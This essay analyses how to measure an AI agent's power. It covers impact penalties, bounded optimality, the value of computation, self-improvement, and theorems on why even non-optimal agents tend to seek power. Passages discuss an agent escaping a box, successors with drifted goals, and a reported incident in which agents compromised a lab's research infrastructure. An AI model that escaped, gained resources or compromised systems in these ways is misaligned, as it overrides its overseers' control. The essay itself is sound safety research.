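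Lindner and colleagues make a similar but more modest suggestion. When AUP simulates delayed effects, it assumes that the agent does nothing after its first action, so a simulated robot that jumps can't plan its landing. They recommend simulating the agent's current policy instead. This would better predict what follows from a jump, but it wouldn't measure how well the agent could pursue other goals.

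Measuring power by the agent's own abilities doesn't answer Armstrong's objection, and it adds new ways to lower the score. A robot could avoid learning to use a tool until just before it needed it, or damage its own ability to plan for the auxiliary goals. The proposal also assigns no penalty for the locked door, since this robot really can't use it.

### Which values to use

On AXRP, Filan asked why the penalty measures the robot's abilities, when the usual complaint about a broken vase is that its owner can no longer use it. Turner replied that it is hard to specify what a person can do, and that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. Turner added that this assumes the robot's ability to achieve a goal reflects how well the person's goal can be met, which isn't always true.

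The locked door shows how that assumption can fail. People in the building use the door every day, and the robot might learn to use it after a correction. To detect this damage, the penalty must use the door's value to someone who can open it. By that standard, the robot's own estimate of 0.1 is wrong, and more training would improve it. The exact value is the better target if some person or corrected robot could actually achieve it. But if the only policy that loses value depends on a password nobody knows, the exact value exaggerates the harm.

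Exact values are a poor guide to whether the robot is gaining power, because they hardly change when the robot becomes able to do something a perfect planner could already do. The penalty for disabling the off-switch is therefore 1 instead of about 250, and the penalty for walking to the omnipotence button is almost zero. To detect gains in power, the values should estimate what the robot would actually achieve if it had each goal. Learned values are useful when they track this closely, but they are misleading if they come from a frozen network or too little experience.

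AUP uses one set of values to limit both damage and gains in power. A designer could instead use two, measuring decreases by what a competent user of the building would lose and increases by what the robot itself would gain. The penalty for locking the door would then be 0.8 even if the robot couldn't open it. The penalty for practising with the handle would also be 0.8, which is right only if gaining a skill counts as gaining power.

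## Computation and memory as forms of power

A robot that learns to use a door handle gains a skill without changing the building. A faster processor or a larger memory can also let an agent do more without changing its surroundings. In their introduction, Turner and colleagues recall a scenario from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, turns the whole planet into computers. The machine needs the computers to search for a proof it doesn't know. An agent with an optimal policy wouldn't need them for that, because if a proof exists and is short enough to type, the agent would type it without searching.

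POWER doesn't increase with computation as such. It takes the maximum over every policy, including those that would require an enormous calculation to find, so a faster processor adds no new ones. Extra memory doesn't help either, because an agent can act optimally in an MDP using only the current state. New hardware changes POWER only if it changes which states the agent can reach, or how quickly and reliably it can reach them.

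### Owning a computer and thinking better

Suppose a robot acquires a computer. If the computer controls a crane, the robot can lift things it couldn't lift before, so its POWER goes up. Its POWER also goes up if it can rent the computer out and spend the money. But if the computer only prints advice about which of two doors to open, the only new states the robot can reach are those with ink on the paper, because it could already open either door. The advice may still be worth more than the crane to a real robot, which may not know which door to open.

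A measure based on pol, the function from goals to the policies this agent would follow, can count both benefits. The crane adds to what a policy can achieve, and the advice improves the policy.

Thinking can also use up resources that an agent needs for acting. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) treats computations as internal actions that may use the same time and energy as external ones. If a robot has 10 units of charge, and uses 1 to examine an option and 5 to travel to the one it chooses, it can examine five options before it leaves. With four more units, it could examine nine. In a model where thinking uses no energy, the extra charge makes no difference, because the robot already has enough to reach any option.

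### The price of search

How much are four more examinations worth? Suppose the options have independent values, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and examining an option reveals its exact value. The agent examines k options and takes the best. All k values are below x with probability x^k, so the best one is above x with probability 1 − x^k. Adding up these probabilities over all x gives the average:

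Expected best value = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − x^k) dx = k/(k + 1)

Under the same formula, a state with n reachable spots had a POWER of n/(n + 1), but here k is the number of options the agent examines, regardless of how many it could reach. Four more units of charge raise the robot's expected value from 0.83 to 0.9.

| Options examined | Expected value | Gain from examining one more |
|---|---|---|
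| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The gains from more search shrink quickly. The agent falls short of a perfect score by 1/(k + 1), so cutting the shortfall to a tenth of its size takes roughly ten times as much search.

If each examination reduces an agent's payoff by c, an agent that fixes the number of examinations k in advance does best with k close to 1/√c − 1. At c = 0.01, it examines nine options and its net payoff is 0.81. With a processor that cuts c by a factor of 100, it examines 99 options and its net payoff rises to 0.98. Cutting c by another factor of 100 would add less than 0.02.

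An agent can do better by deciding after each examination whether to continue. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, calculates the expected benefit of a further evaluation as the average amount by which the new value beats the current best, counting zero when it doesn't. In the uniform example, this is (1 − m)²/2, where m is the best value so far. At c = 0.01, the expected benefit of another examination exceeds c until the agent finds an option worth at least 0.86. With an unlimited supply of options, this agent on average examines about seven and nets 0.86 after subtracting c for each examination. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe similar designs by Herbert Simon, which search until they reach a preset "aspiration level".

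These figures depend on the options being independent. If every move in a chess position loses, examining more moves gains nothing. Other relations between options reduce the number of evaluations needed. Suppose 1,000 values rise to a single peak and then fall. Comparing two neighbours in the middle shows which side the peak is on, so ten such comparisons, or 20 evaluations, are enough to find the best option, which is worth 0.999 on average. If the same values were in random order, the best option found in 20 evaluations would be worth 0.95 on average.

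Returns to computation don't always diminish. When an agent guesses the code to a safe with 10,000 possible codes, each new try adds the same 1/10,000 to its chance of success. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper that uses the hours before dawn to compute better delivery routes for three cities. Five hours of computing can save at most 2.5 units of cost, but six hours can save 4 if all six go to one city. They note that returns tend to diminish, but that many algorithms have a setup phase with no improvement, and some start improving again when they switch to a different method.

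Noise sets a limit on what search can achieve. Suppose a reading shows an option's true value with probability q and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that takes the option with the highest reading then gets, on average,

q × k/(k + 1) + (1 − q) × 1/2

With q = 0.5, the chosen option's average value is 0.70 when the agent examines nine options and 0.745 when it examines 99, and it stays below 0.75 however many the agent examines. An agent with q = 0.65 averages 0.76 with only nine options, so better judgment can help more than any amount of extra search. The agent with 99 noisy readings would also overrate its choice, since the highest reading averages 0.99, compared with an actual average value of 0.745.

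### One bit in a corridor

Memory can matter even when there is nothing to calculate. Suppose a robot enters a corridor where a lamp glows green or red with equal chance. Green means the charger is to the left at the far end, and red means it is to the right. The robot can't see the lamp after passing it, and the rest of the corridor looks the same either way. A robot with no memory has to choose its turn from what it sees at the end, so it finds the charger half the time. A robot that can store one bit can remember the lamp's color and find the charger every time.

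In an MDP, the state at the far end has to include the lamp's colour, because the result of turning left depends on it. The optimal policy can read the colour from the state, so a measure that assumes the full state is visible gives both robots a score of 1. Treating the colour as hidden, as in a POMDP, doesn't distinguish the robots either, because an optimal POMDP policy can use everything the agent has observed, so the colour is still available at the far end. To tell the robots apart, a measure has to limit what the policy can remember as well as what it can see.

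Each added bit of memory can help more than the last, even when each added unit of search helps less. Suppose ten lamps at the entrance show the correct turns for ten numbered junctions. There are 1,024 possible routes, and a robot with b bits of memory can distinguish at most 2^b of them, so its best chance of getting every turn right is 2^b/1,024. The first bit raises that chance from about 0.1% to 0.2%, and the tenth raises it from 50% to 100%.

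A robot can also store information outside itself. If the corridor with one lamp is wide enough, a robot without memory can keep to the left wall after a green light and to the right wall after a red one, then turn towards that wall at the far end. Widening the corridor raises this robot's chance of success from 1/2 to 1 but leaves the optimal-policy score at 1.

When several agents interact, less memory can leave them all better off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players who repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds. If the players' complexity is unlimited, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. If each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number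 of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

### Making resources inputs to pol

One way to include computation and memory in a measure of power is to add them to the inputs of the goal-to-policy function:

policy = pol(R, γ, k, b)

Here k is the number of options the agent can examine before each decision, and b is its memory in bits. The bounded version of POWER then depends on the agent's resources as well as its state, so one can change either while holding the other fixed. For example, suppose a robot might be in a room with 9 options or one with 99, all with independent uniform values:

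| Measure | Room with 9 options | Room with 99 options |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that examines 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Robot that examines 99 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Optimal policy | 0.9 | 0.99 |

A robot gains nothing from a faster computer while it is in the small room, or from moving to the large room while its computer is slow. Whether either change counts as seeking power therefore depends on whether the robot has already made the other. An optimal-policy measure counts moving to the large room as a gain in power even if the robot can't use the extra options.

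It is hard to find out how pol responds to k and b. Counting operations isn't enough, because programs use them differently. In Russell's experiments with the board game Othello, a program that estimated the value of each further evaluation beat a standard search program by six games to two. The winner examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games are a small sample, but a measure based on search size would have ranked the losing program higher by a factor of 60.

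Treating inputs as fixed also ignores an agent's decisions about its own resources. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* notes that AI agents constantly decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in deciding what to do. It contrasts resource limits, which the operating system imposes regardless of a program's purpose, with budgets, which an agent weighs against the value of its goal. Modelling such an agent requires treating computations as actions that use resources.

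### Paying for each computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to do. I. J. Good and James Matheson independently proposed versions of it in 1968, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in the late 1980s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.

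Conitzer and Sandholm give an example of a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Site A has a 1/8 chance of gold, worth 5. Site B has a 1/2 chance of silver, worth 3, and site C has a 1/2 chance of copper, worth 2. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units and the copper test takes two, and both always give the right answer. The gold test takes two units and is wrong one time in 15.

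The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, because no result from a copper test could change where it digs. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan raises the robot's expected value from 1.5 to 2.28. If the robot knew what was at every site, it would average 2.59. An optimal-policy measure would also give it 2.59 if the model contained that information. The same calculation works if the tests are computations instead of physical measurements.

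Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, charge a fixed cost c for each computation and score the agent by

E[ (highest estimated value when it stops) − c × N ]

where N is the number of computations it performs. They prove that the best policy's average N is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. With 99 uniform options and c = 0.01, the limit is 49.

Hay and colleagues show that an agent tends to stop computing too early if it stops as soon as no single computation would improve its choice enough to justify the resources used. Suppose one option is worth exactly 0.5. Another succeeds or fails at an unknown rate, with every rate equally likely at first, and one simulation of it has already failed. Its estimated value is now 1/3. A success in the next simulation would raise the estimate only to 1/2, so one more simulation alone can't improve the choice.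 But two successes in a row would raise it to 0.6. This happens one time in six, so a plan that allows for both simulations raises the expected value of the choice by 1/60, or about 0.017, before subtracting the resources they use.

Choosing computations well can improve an agent's performance. Hay and colleagues adapted a program that plays Go on a small board. Before choosing a move, the new version estimated the value of running more simulations, stopped early when they seemed worthless, and saved the unused ones for later moves. With an allowance of 10,000 simulated games per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that used the standard selection rule.

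Metareasoning can express what an agent loses by thinking in the same units as its reward. But the definition assumes that the agent selects its computations optimally, and that selecting them takes no time or computation. The idealization now applies to the choice of what to compute, which Russell and Subramanian observe is often harder than the original decision. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing which option to evaluate first is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as SAT, even when each evaluation takes one step and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. If the definition also counted the time spent on that choice, it would still have to explain how the agent decides how long to spend on it.

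### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian stop this regress by comparing whole programs instead of single computations. They fix a machine M and a set of environments E with probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest expected score of all the programs that M can run:

best program = argmax over programs l that run on M of V(l, M, E)

The score V depends on what the machine actually does and when. A program that spends too long deciding how to think acts late and scores lower, so V already accounts for that decision and no further level of analysis is needed. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that the definition always has a solution because a machine with finite speed and memory can run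 only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their definition with three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and leads to an action worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and leads to one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and leads to one worth 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best rule it has finished. Running only the second rule scores 0.25, and no other sequence scores more. On a machine twice as fast, running only the third rule scores 0.455, also the maximum. Doubling the speed therefore raises the score by about 0.2 for an owner who always installs the best program.

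To turn this into a measure of power, one also has to average over goals, and the order of operations matters again. If the maximum comes first inside the average, each goal gets its own program, which can have the right answer written into it. The measure should instead choose one program that takes the goal R as an input:

Power of machine M in state s = max over programs l of E[ value of running l with goal R from s ]

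As with time limits on strategies, the set E of environments has to be too varied for the machine to store an answer for each one.

Bounded optimality takes full account of the machine's limits, but it assumes that someone has already found the best program and ignores the computation needed to find it. This search is far larger than the agent's own search. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. They find the best programs among simple sequences of decision rules, such as those in a mail-sorting machine, but expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs. They also show that if learned rules are within 0.02 of the best possible and the estimates of their quality are within 0.01, the resulting program is very likely to be within 0.04 of the best.

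Their weaker definition, asymptotic bounded optimality, accepts a program if, in sufficiently complex environments, it would do at least as well on a machine k times faster as any rival does on the original machine. Ignoring constant factors in speed makes theorems easier to prove, which is much the same reason that the complexity classes in Dima and Jamroga's account of ability ignore them. But the definition is too coarse for valuing a computer, because two machines may differ only by a constant factor in speed.

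### When the environment runs the agent

In bounded optimality the machine is still separate from the world, so the agent cannot add a processor and nobody can switch the machine off. Orseau and Ring (2012) remove this separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In their model the agent's program is part of the environment's state, and the environment's laws carry out the program's computations. Those laws determine how much the agent can compute, so there is no separate time limit.

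They suggest picturing the agent as a square of cells in Conway's Game of Life. Some of the cells form a pattern called the heart, and the agent earns 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders come from outside the square and can destroy the heart. The agent's thinking consists of cells changing state under the same rules that move the gliders, and the gliders get closer while it thinks.

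The value of the agent's history so far is

V(history) = Σ over p of ρ(p | history) × [ w × u(history, p) + V(history, p) ]

where p is the next content of the agent's part of the world, ρ gives its probability, u is the utility, and w is a weight that depends on the time. The formula has no maximum over actions. Once the program is in place, whatever it does is just what the environment does next. Orseau and Ring take a maximum only once, over initial programs up to a certain length.

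A measure of what one particular agent can do doesn't need even that maximum. One could write different goals into the agent's existing program, let the environment run, and average the results. The average would include the effects of slow thinking, lost memory and new hardware without a separate term for each. The method would also cover agents that rewrite their own algorithms. However, it only works if the program has a place to put a goal, and a trained network may not have one.

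This generality makes almost everything hard to calculate. The probabilities ρ have to describe the whole world, including the agent's hardware, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about them. Taking the maximum over initial programs again assumes perfection, this time in the choice of program.

An agent that tries to use such a model itself has the further problem of predicting its own computation, which is part of the world. Orseau and Ring avoid this by scoring programs from outside. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes a reply by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They agree that embedded agents fit the real world better, but show that in one model based on formal logic, a simple approach to self-reference can let an agent put off an important task forever.

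It also becomes unclear whose power the score measures. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear as soon as the two interact. If a robot rents a data centre and runs half its planning there, someone has to decide whether the data centre is part of the robot or one of its possessions.

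## Self-improvement and the difference between present and later power

Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive, acquiring resources, and improving their own thinking. An agent that thinks better is more likely to find a plan that works, whether it wants to cure a disease or make paperclips. Tarsney says cognitive enhancement is clearly a way for an agent to gain power, as are acquiring resources and information.

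Bostrom defines such a goal as one that, if reached, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, though not necessarily all of them. He concludes only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. An agent with a reliable adviser, for example, may gain little from improving its own thinking, and one with an hour left to finish a job may do better to spend that hour on the job.

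### An agent with nothing to improve

Even the cautious claim can't be stated in terms of POWER. If the coin-flipping robot in Right 1 installs a program that makes it plan perfectly, its POWER stays at 2/3, while its score on the bounded version rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If installing the program takes a step, an agent already following the best policy gains nothing from that step, whatever its goal.

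Tarsney's own model has the same limitation, since it also assumes a perfect maximizer. The decision tree could be restricted to plans the agent is able to find, so that an upgrade would add branches. But the tree would then describe the agent as well as its surroundings, so it would in effect be a bounded measure.

### The agent in the box

After Turner's 2020 talk, Rob Miles asked how power could ever change over time. We want to say that an agent gains power when it gets out of a box, but if it has thought of a good plan for getting out while still inside, doesn't it already have that power?

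Turner agreed that this was a big issue for any account based on optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect its estimate of its own power to rise, because today's estimate is already the average of what it might be tomorrow. It sees its power change only when something surprises it. If escape is too hard for the agent, or it thinks so, it will see itself as having much more power only once someone lets it out.

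Some numbers help here. Say the agent scores 0.5 if it has to stay in the box and 0.9 outside, and its plan works four times in five, with one try. Ignoring the delay, its score inside is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Success raises the score by 0.08 and failure lowers it by 0.32, so the expected change is zero. Miles is right about this agent, because it already has most of the power that escape would bring, and with a plan that never fails it would have all of it. An agent that knows no plan scores 0.5, and its score rises to 0.9 if someone opens the door.

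POWER does not depend on whether the agent knows the plan. For any goal, the best policy from inside the box is worth at least as much as leaving and then acting optimally, apart from the time it takes to leave. So when γ is near 1, no action raises POWER on average. A perfect agent can keep its power, lose it, or gain some by luck, so "power-seeking" can only mean choosing the action that gives up the least power.

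Turner's answer needs a qualification for agents that learn. A first-year medical student with perfectly consistent beliefs expects to be a much better doctor in ten years, but doesn't have that skill today. Consistency only prevents the student from expecting a rise in an estimate that already includes those ten years.

### Three readings of an agent's power

The student's case suggests three quantities that a bounded measure could report:

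- **Present power** is what the agent achieves with its current skill, which stays frozen.
- **Power at a deadline** is what it achieves after a fixed time for learning.
- **Eventual power** is what it achieves after all the improvement it could bring about.

Suppose an agent chooses one option each day from 99 new ones, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that examines k options and takes the best gets an average value of k/(k + 1). A fixed searcher examines nine every day. A quick learner examines four today and 19 every day from tomorrow on. A self-improver examines one today, but each night it rewrites its search program to double that number, up to all 99.

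| Agent | Present power | Power after one day | Eventual power | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed searcher | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Quick learner | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Self-improver | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A different agent ranks highest under each reading. The self-improver starts out no better than a random choice, overtakes the fixed searcher on the fourth day of rewriting and the quick learner on the fifth, and ends up as good as a perfect agent.

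A time limit can also change how real systems rank. For its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gave machine-learning research problems to 61 human experts and to agents built on two early models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per problem, every agent outperformed the humans, but with eight hours the humans beat the best agent scores. The limit applied to time spent working on the problem, not studying beforehand, but a ranking made at two hours would still have been wrong at eight.

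One can also avoid choosing a single date. If the modeller lets the agent keep rewriting itself while it pursues its goal, the score becomes a weighted average of all the days:

Score = (1 − γ) × (score today + γ × score tomorrow + γ² × score the day after + …)

If later results are discounted by a factor of γ per day, the total measures present power when γ is near 0 and approaches what the agent eventually achieves when γ is near 1. The self-improver scores higher than the fixed searcher if γ is above about 0.92. Without discounting, the self-improver's running total stays behind the fixed searcher's until the fourteenth day because of its early losses.

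Eventual power differs from the optimal-policy score only if it is limited to improvements the agent would actually find and make. A robot that can edit its own program could type in the ideal one tonight, but only in the sense that some sequence of key presses would produce it, just as the reader could buy the winning lottery ticket. If that counts, the robot's eventual power is just its optimal-policy score. Finding improvements takes skill at improving programs, which the self-improver has, though it is hopeless at choosing options. Eventual power therefore depends on present skill, but not on present skill at the task itself.

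### What can go wrong between now and later

The self-improver's gains shrink even though the number of options it searches grows exponentially. Doubling from one option to two adds 0.17 to its score, but doubling from 32 to 64 adds 0.015. In other tasks the gains might stay constant, as they do for an agent that tries codes on a safe.

A rewrite can also fail. Suppose each one has a 5% chance of permanently breaking the program, after which the agent picks at random and averages 0.5. An agent that makes all seven rewrites needed to examine 99 options then has an expected final score of 0.84. Stopping after five would raise that slightly, to 0.86. Either way, the agent now ranks below the fixed searcher, whose eventual score of 0.90 was the lowest in the table before counting failures. With a backup copy and a test that catches the fault, a failed rewrite would delay the agent by only a day,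 provided the broken program isn't the one running the test.

Now suppose nothing breaks, but each rewrite has a 5% chance of producing a successor with an unrelated goal. Such a successor's choices are no better than random by the original goal, so the expected score is again 0.84. The changed goal reduces the original agent's power but doesn't make the system in the box any weaker. The successor still picks the best of the 99 options, so the people guarding the box face a system that scores 0.99 by its own goal.

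Self-improvement can conflict with preserving one's final goals, which is also on Tarsney's list of proposed intermediate goals. If a paperclip maximizer turns into a paperclip minimizer, there will probably be fewer paperclips. An agent that can't check its successor's goals therefore has a reason to put off an upgrade that would otherwise help with almost anything. Developers face a similar problem with their own aims. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's warning that if AI systems come to build their successors, rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lose control.

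Finally, the agent may need computers that belong to someone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it put further restrictions on a model called Astra, and the number of processors allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so Astra's prospects of improvement fell but those of AI systems in general hardly did.

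### Fast or slow

The case for fast self-improvement is that a better researcher produces the next improvement sooner. Suppose each improvement makes the agent r times as fast at research, while the next one takes d times as much work. The time between improvements is then multiplied by d/r each round. If the first takes 12 months, r is 2 and d is 1.5, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and any number of improvements fit within four years. If d is 3, they take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the researcher keeps getting faster. The model must fail at some point, since nothing improves without limit, but it shows that the disagreement is over whether r is larger than d. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months once AI agents automate the research.

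Some direct evidence on the speed of self-improvement comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. But the estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders also can't check the strongest part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic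 in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

Sceptics mostly argue that some steps in research don't speed up. If AI does half the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old pace, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would just double the speed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep the hard-to-specify work that falls between tasks, so automating every task would still leave a human bottleneck. Narayanan points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code but the pace of releases has risen only moderately. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that human attention is such a bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

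Researchers disagree about how much a bottleneck matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if research labour became about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or about a 40-fold gain on Redwood's reading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts tend to start from benchmarks, which overstate what models can do. The length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, extrapolated from benchmark scores, is 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own research and 41 times what Google observed. Improvement could still be fast later, because a bottleneck lasts only until someone automates it, but these findings make it harder to assume a long run of ever-shorter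 rounds of improvement.

The laboratories' figures for late 2026 suggest that present and later power already differ in practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. These results rest on ratings by Claude models. OpenAI published its own figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). As Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. Someone judging Claude by its present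 power in February would have given it almost no credit for leading research, yet six months later it led about a quarter of the work. But people and models made that gain together, using the company's computers, so it is better evidence about a laboratory's eventual power than about how powerful a single model could make itself.

METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models depends on the same distinction. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold based only on present power would give no warning until the improvement had already happened.

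## Whether agents that are not optimal still tend to seek power

How capable a system is and whether it would try to gain power are separate questions. Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about the second for agents that always follow an optimal policy, and later researchers extended it to agents that don't.

We can drop the assumption of optimality by changing how the agent chooses, for example by letting it settle for a good enough option or follow whatever policy its training produced. We can also change how we score the states its choices lead to, by asking what this agent could do there instead of what a perfect agent could do. Most extensions of the theorem make only the first change. Turner and Tadepalli cover many kinds of imperfect agent, but they still call a policy power-seeking if it leads to states with high average optimal value. By that standard, an agent can gain power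 by moving to a new state even if it will never find the best options there.

### The original theorem

Suppose someone locks the left door in the six-state building, so that the robot in Hall can only switch off or enter the right-hand room. At a discount rate near 1, only the state it settles in matters, and that can be Off, Right 1 or Right 2. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six ways, or permutations. An optimal robot switches off in the two permutations where Off has the 10, and enters the room in the other four.

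More permutations favour the room because it contains a copy of the other option. If we relabel Off as Right 1, "stay in Off" becomes "stay in Right 1". The theorem applies whenever one set of options contains a copy of another. For every reward function, at least as many permutations then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues suspected that the effect would grow with the number of copies, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that if the larger set contains n copies, at least n times as many permutations favour it as favour the smaller one. The room contains two copies of Off, and the ratio is four to two.

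The theorem counts every permutation equally, however unlikely anyone is to give a robot the resulting goal. A designer who wants the robot to switch off can still assign the value of 10 to Off.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli noticed that this argument requires only that swapping two rewards can redirect the robot's choice, even if the robot doesn't pick the best option. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* from A to B if some fixed swap of its parameters makes B more likely than A whenever A was more likely before the swap. The parameters don't have to be rewards. A robot with a dial numbered 1 to 6 that switches off only at 1 is also retargetable, because swapping 1 with any other number sends it into the room.

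Suppose there are n such swaps, and different swaps never lead to the same setting. Each setting that favours A then has n partners of its own that favour B, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The table gives the chance that the robot ends up in Off under several rules for choosing among the three states:

| Rule | Off has 10 | Off has 5 | Off has 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
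| Pick the best state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Pick the worst state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Draw two at random, keep the better | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1/3 |
| Pick at random among states worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Pick each state with probability proportional to e^reward | 0.993 | 0.007 | Almost 0 | 1/3 |
| Pick at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always pick Off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the rules except the last lead to Off one time in three on average, even the one that picks the worst state. These rules distinguish the three states only by their rewards, so each state is chosen equally often over all the permutations. Two of the states are in the room, so the agent ends up there two times in three. The tendency to stay on therefore comes from the number of options, not from the agent's skill.

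Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, as long as the swaps leave the full set of outcomes unchanged. This covers the first six rules in the table. It also covers quantilizers, which pick at random from a top fraction of options (the top 10%, for example), if every option starts with equal weight.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that favour particular outcomes regardless of reward, such as always picking Off. It can also fail for a quantilizer with unequal weights. Suppose the weights come from watching a careful operator, with 0.9 on Off and 0.05 on each spot in the room, and the quantilizer draws from the top half by reward. When Off has the lowest reward, the two spots make up only 0.1 of that 0.5 and Off makes up the other 0.4, so the robot still switches off with probability 0.8. Turner and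 Tadepalli conjecture that the theorem still holds if no option in the smaller set has more weight than any option in the larger one.

### Choosing an outcome and reaching it

All these rules assume that the robot reaches whichever state it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a random destination.

Suppose a robot must pass through ten junctions to reach any of 1,000 rooms, and each junction has two exits, one of which switches the robot off. If the robot picks one of the 1,001 end states (the rooms plus being switched off) at random and has the skill to reach it, it ends up switched off one time in 1,001. If it instead picks an exit at random at each junction, it gets through to the rooms only one time in 1,024.

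Agents usually have to learn that skill. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, an agent can take any of five actions and has 100 trials to find out which is best. It usually repeats the action that looks best so far, but explores with probability ε. It ends up choosing the best action with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)^100

which is 0.92 at ε = 0.1. The agent's final choice therefore follows the rewards, and at least four times as many permutations favour the last four actions as favour the first. With only ten trials, the guarantee drops to 0.22. An agent that started out favouring the first action might then never discover anything better.

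Turner and Tadepalli's longest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets in a temple full of traps. The first room contains only a key, and they ask whether an agent will leave the room. An agent that could bring about any possible screen after 1,000 steps would leave under most reward functions, because most of those screens can appear only if the player has left the first room.

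Finding the best screen would take an exhaustive search, so Turner and Tadepalli consider learning algorithms that earn a reward for each item held at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, isn't retargetable because it never leaves the first room, whatever the items are worth. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms can also find a sword. It would stay in the first room for the key only if the key were worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would then make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built for exploration, can probably find items all over the level. The key's value can then be swapped with that of the sword, a torch or an amulet, so at least three times as many permutations of the rewards lead it to leave as to stay.

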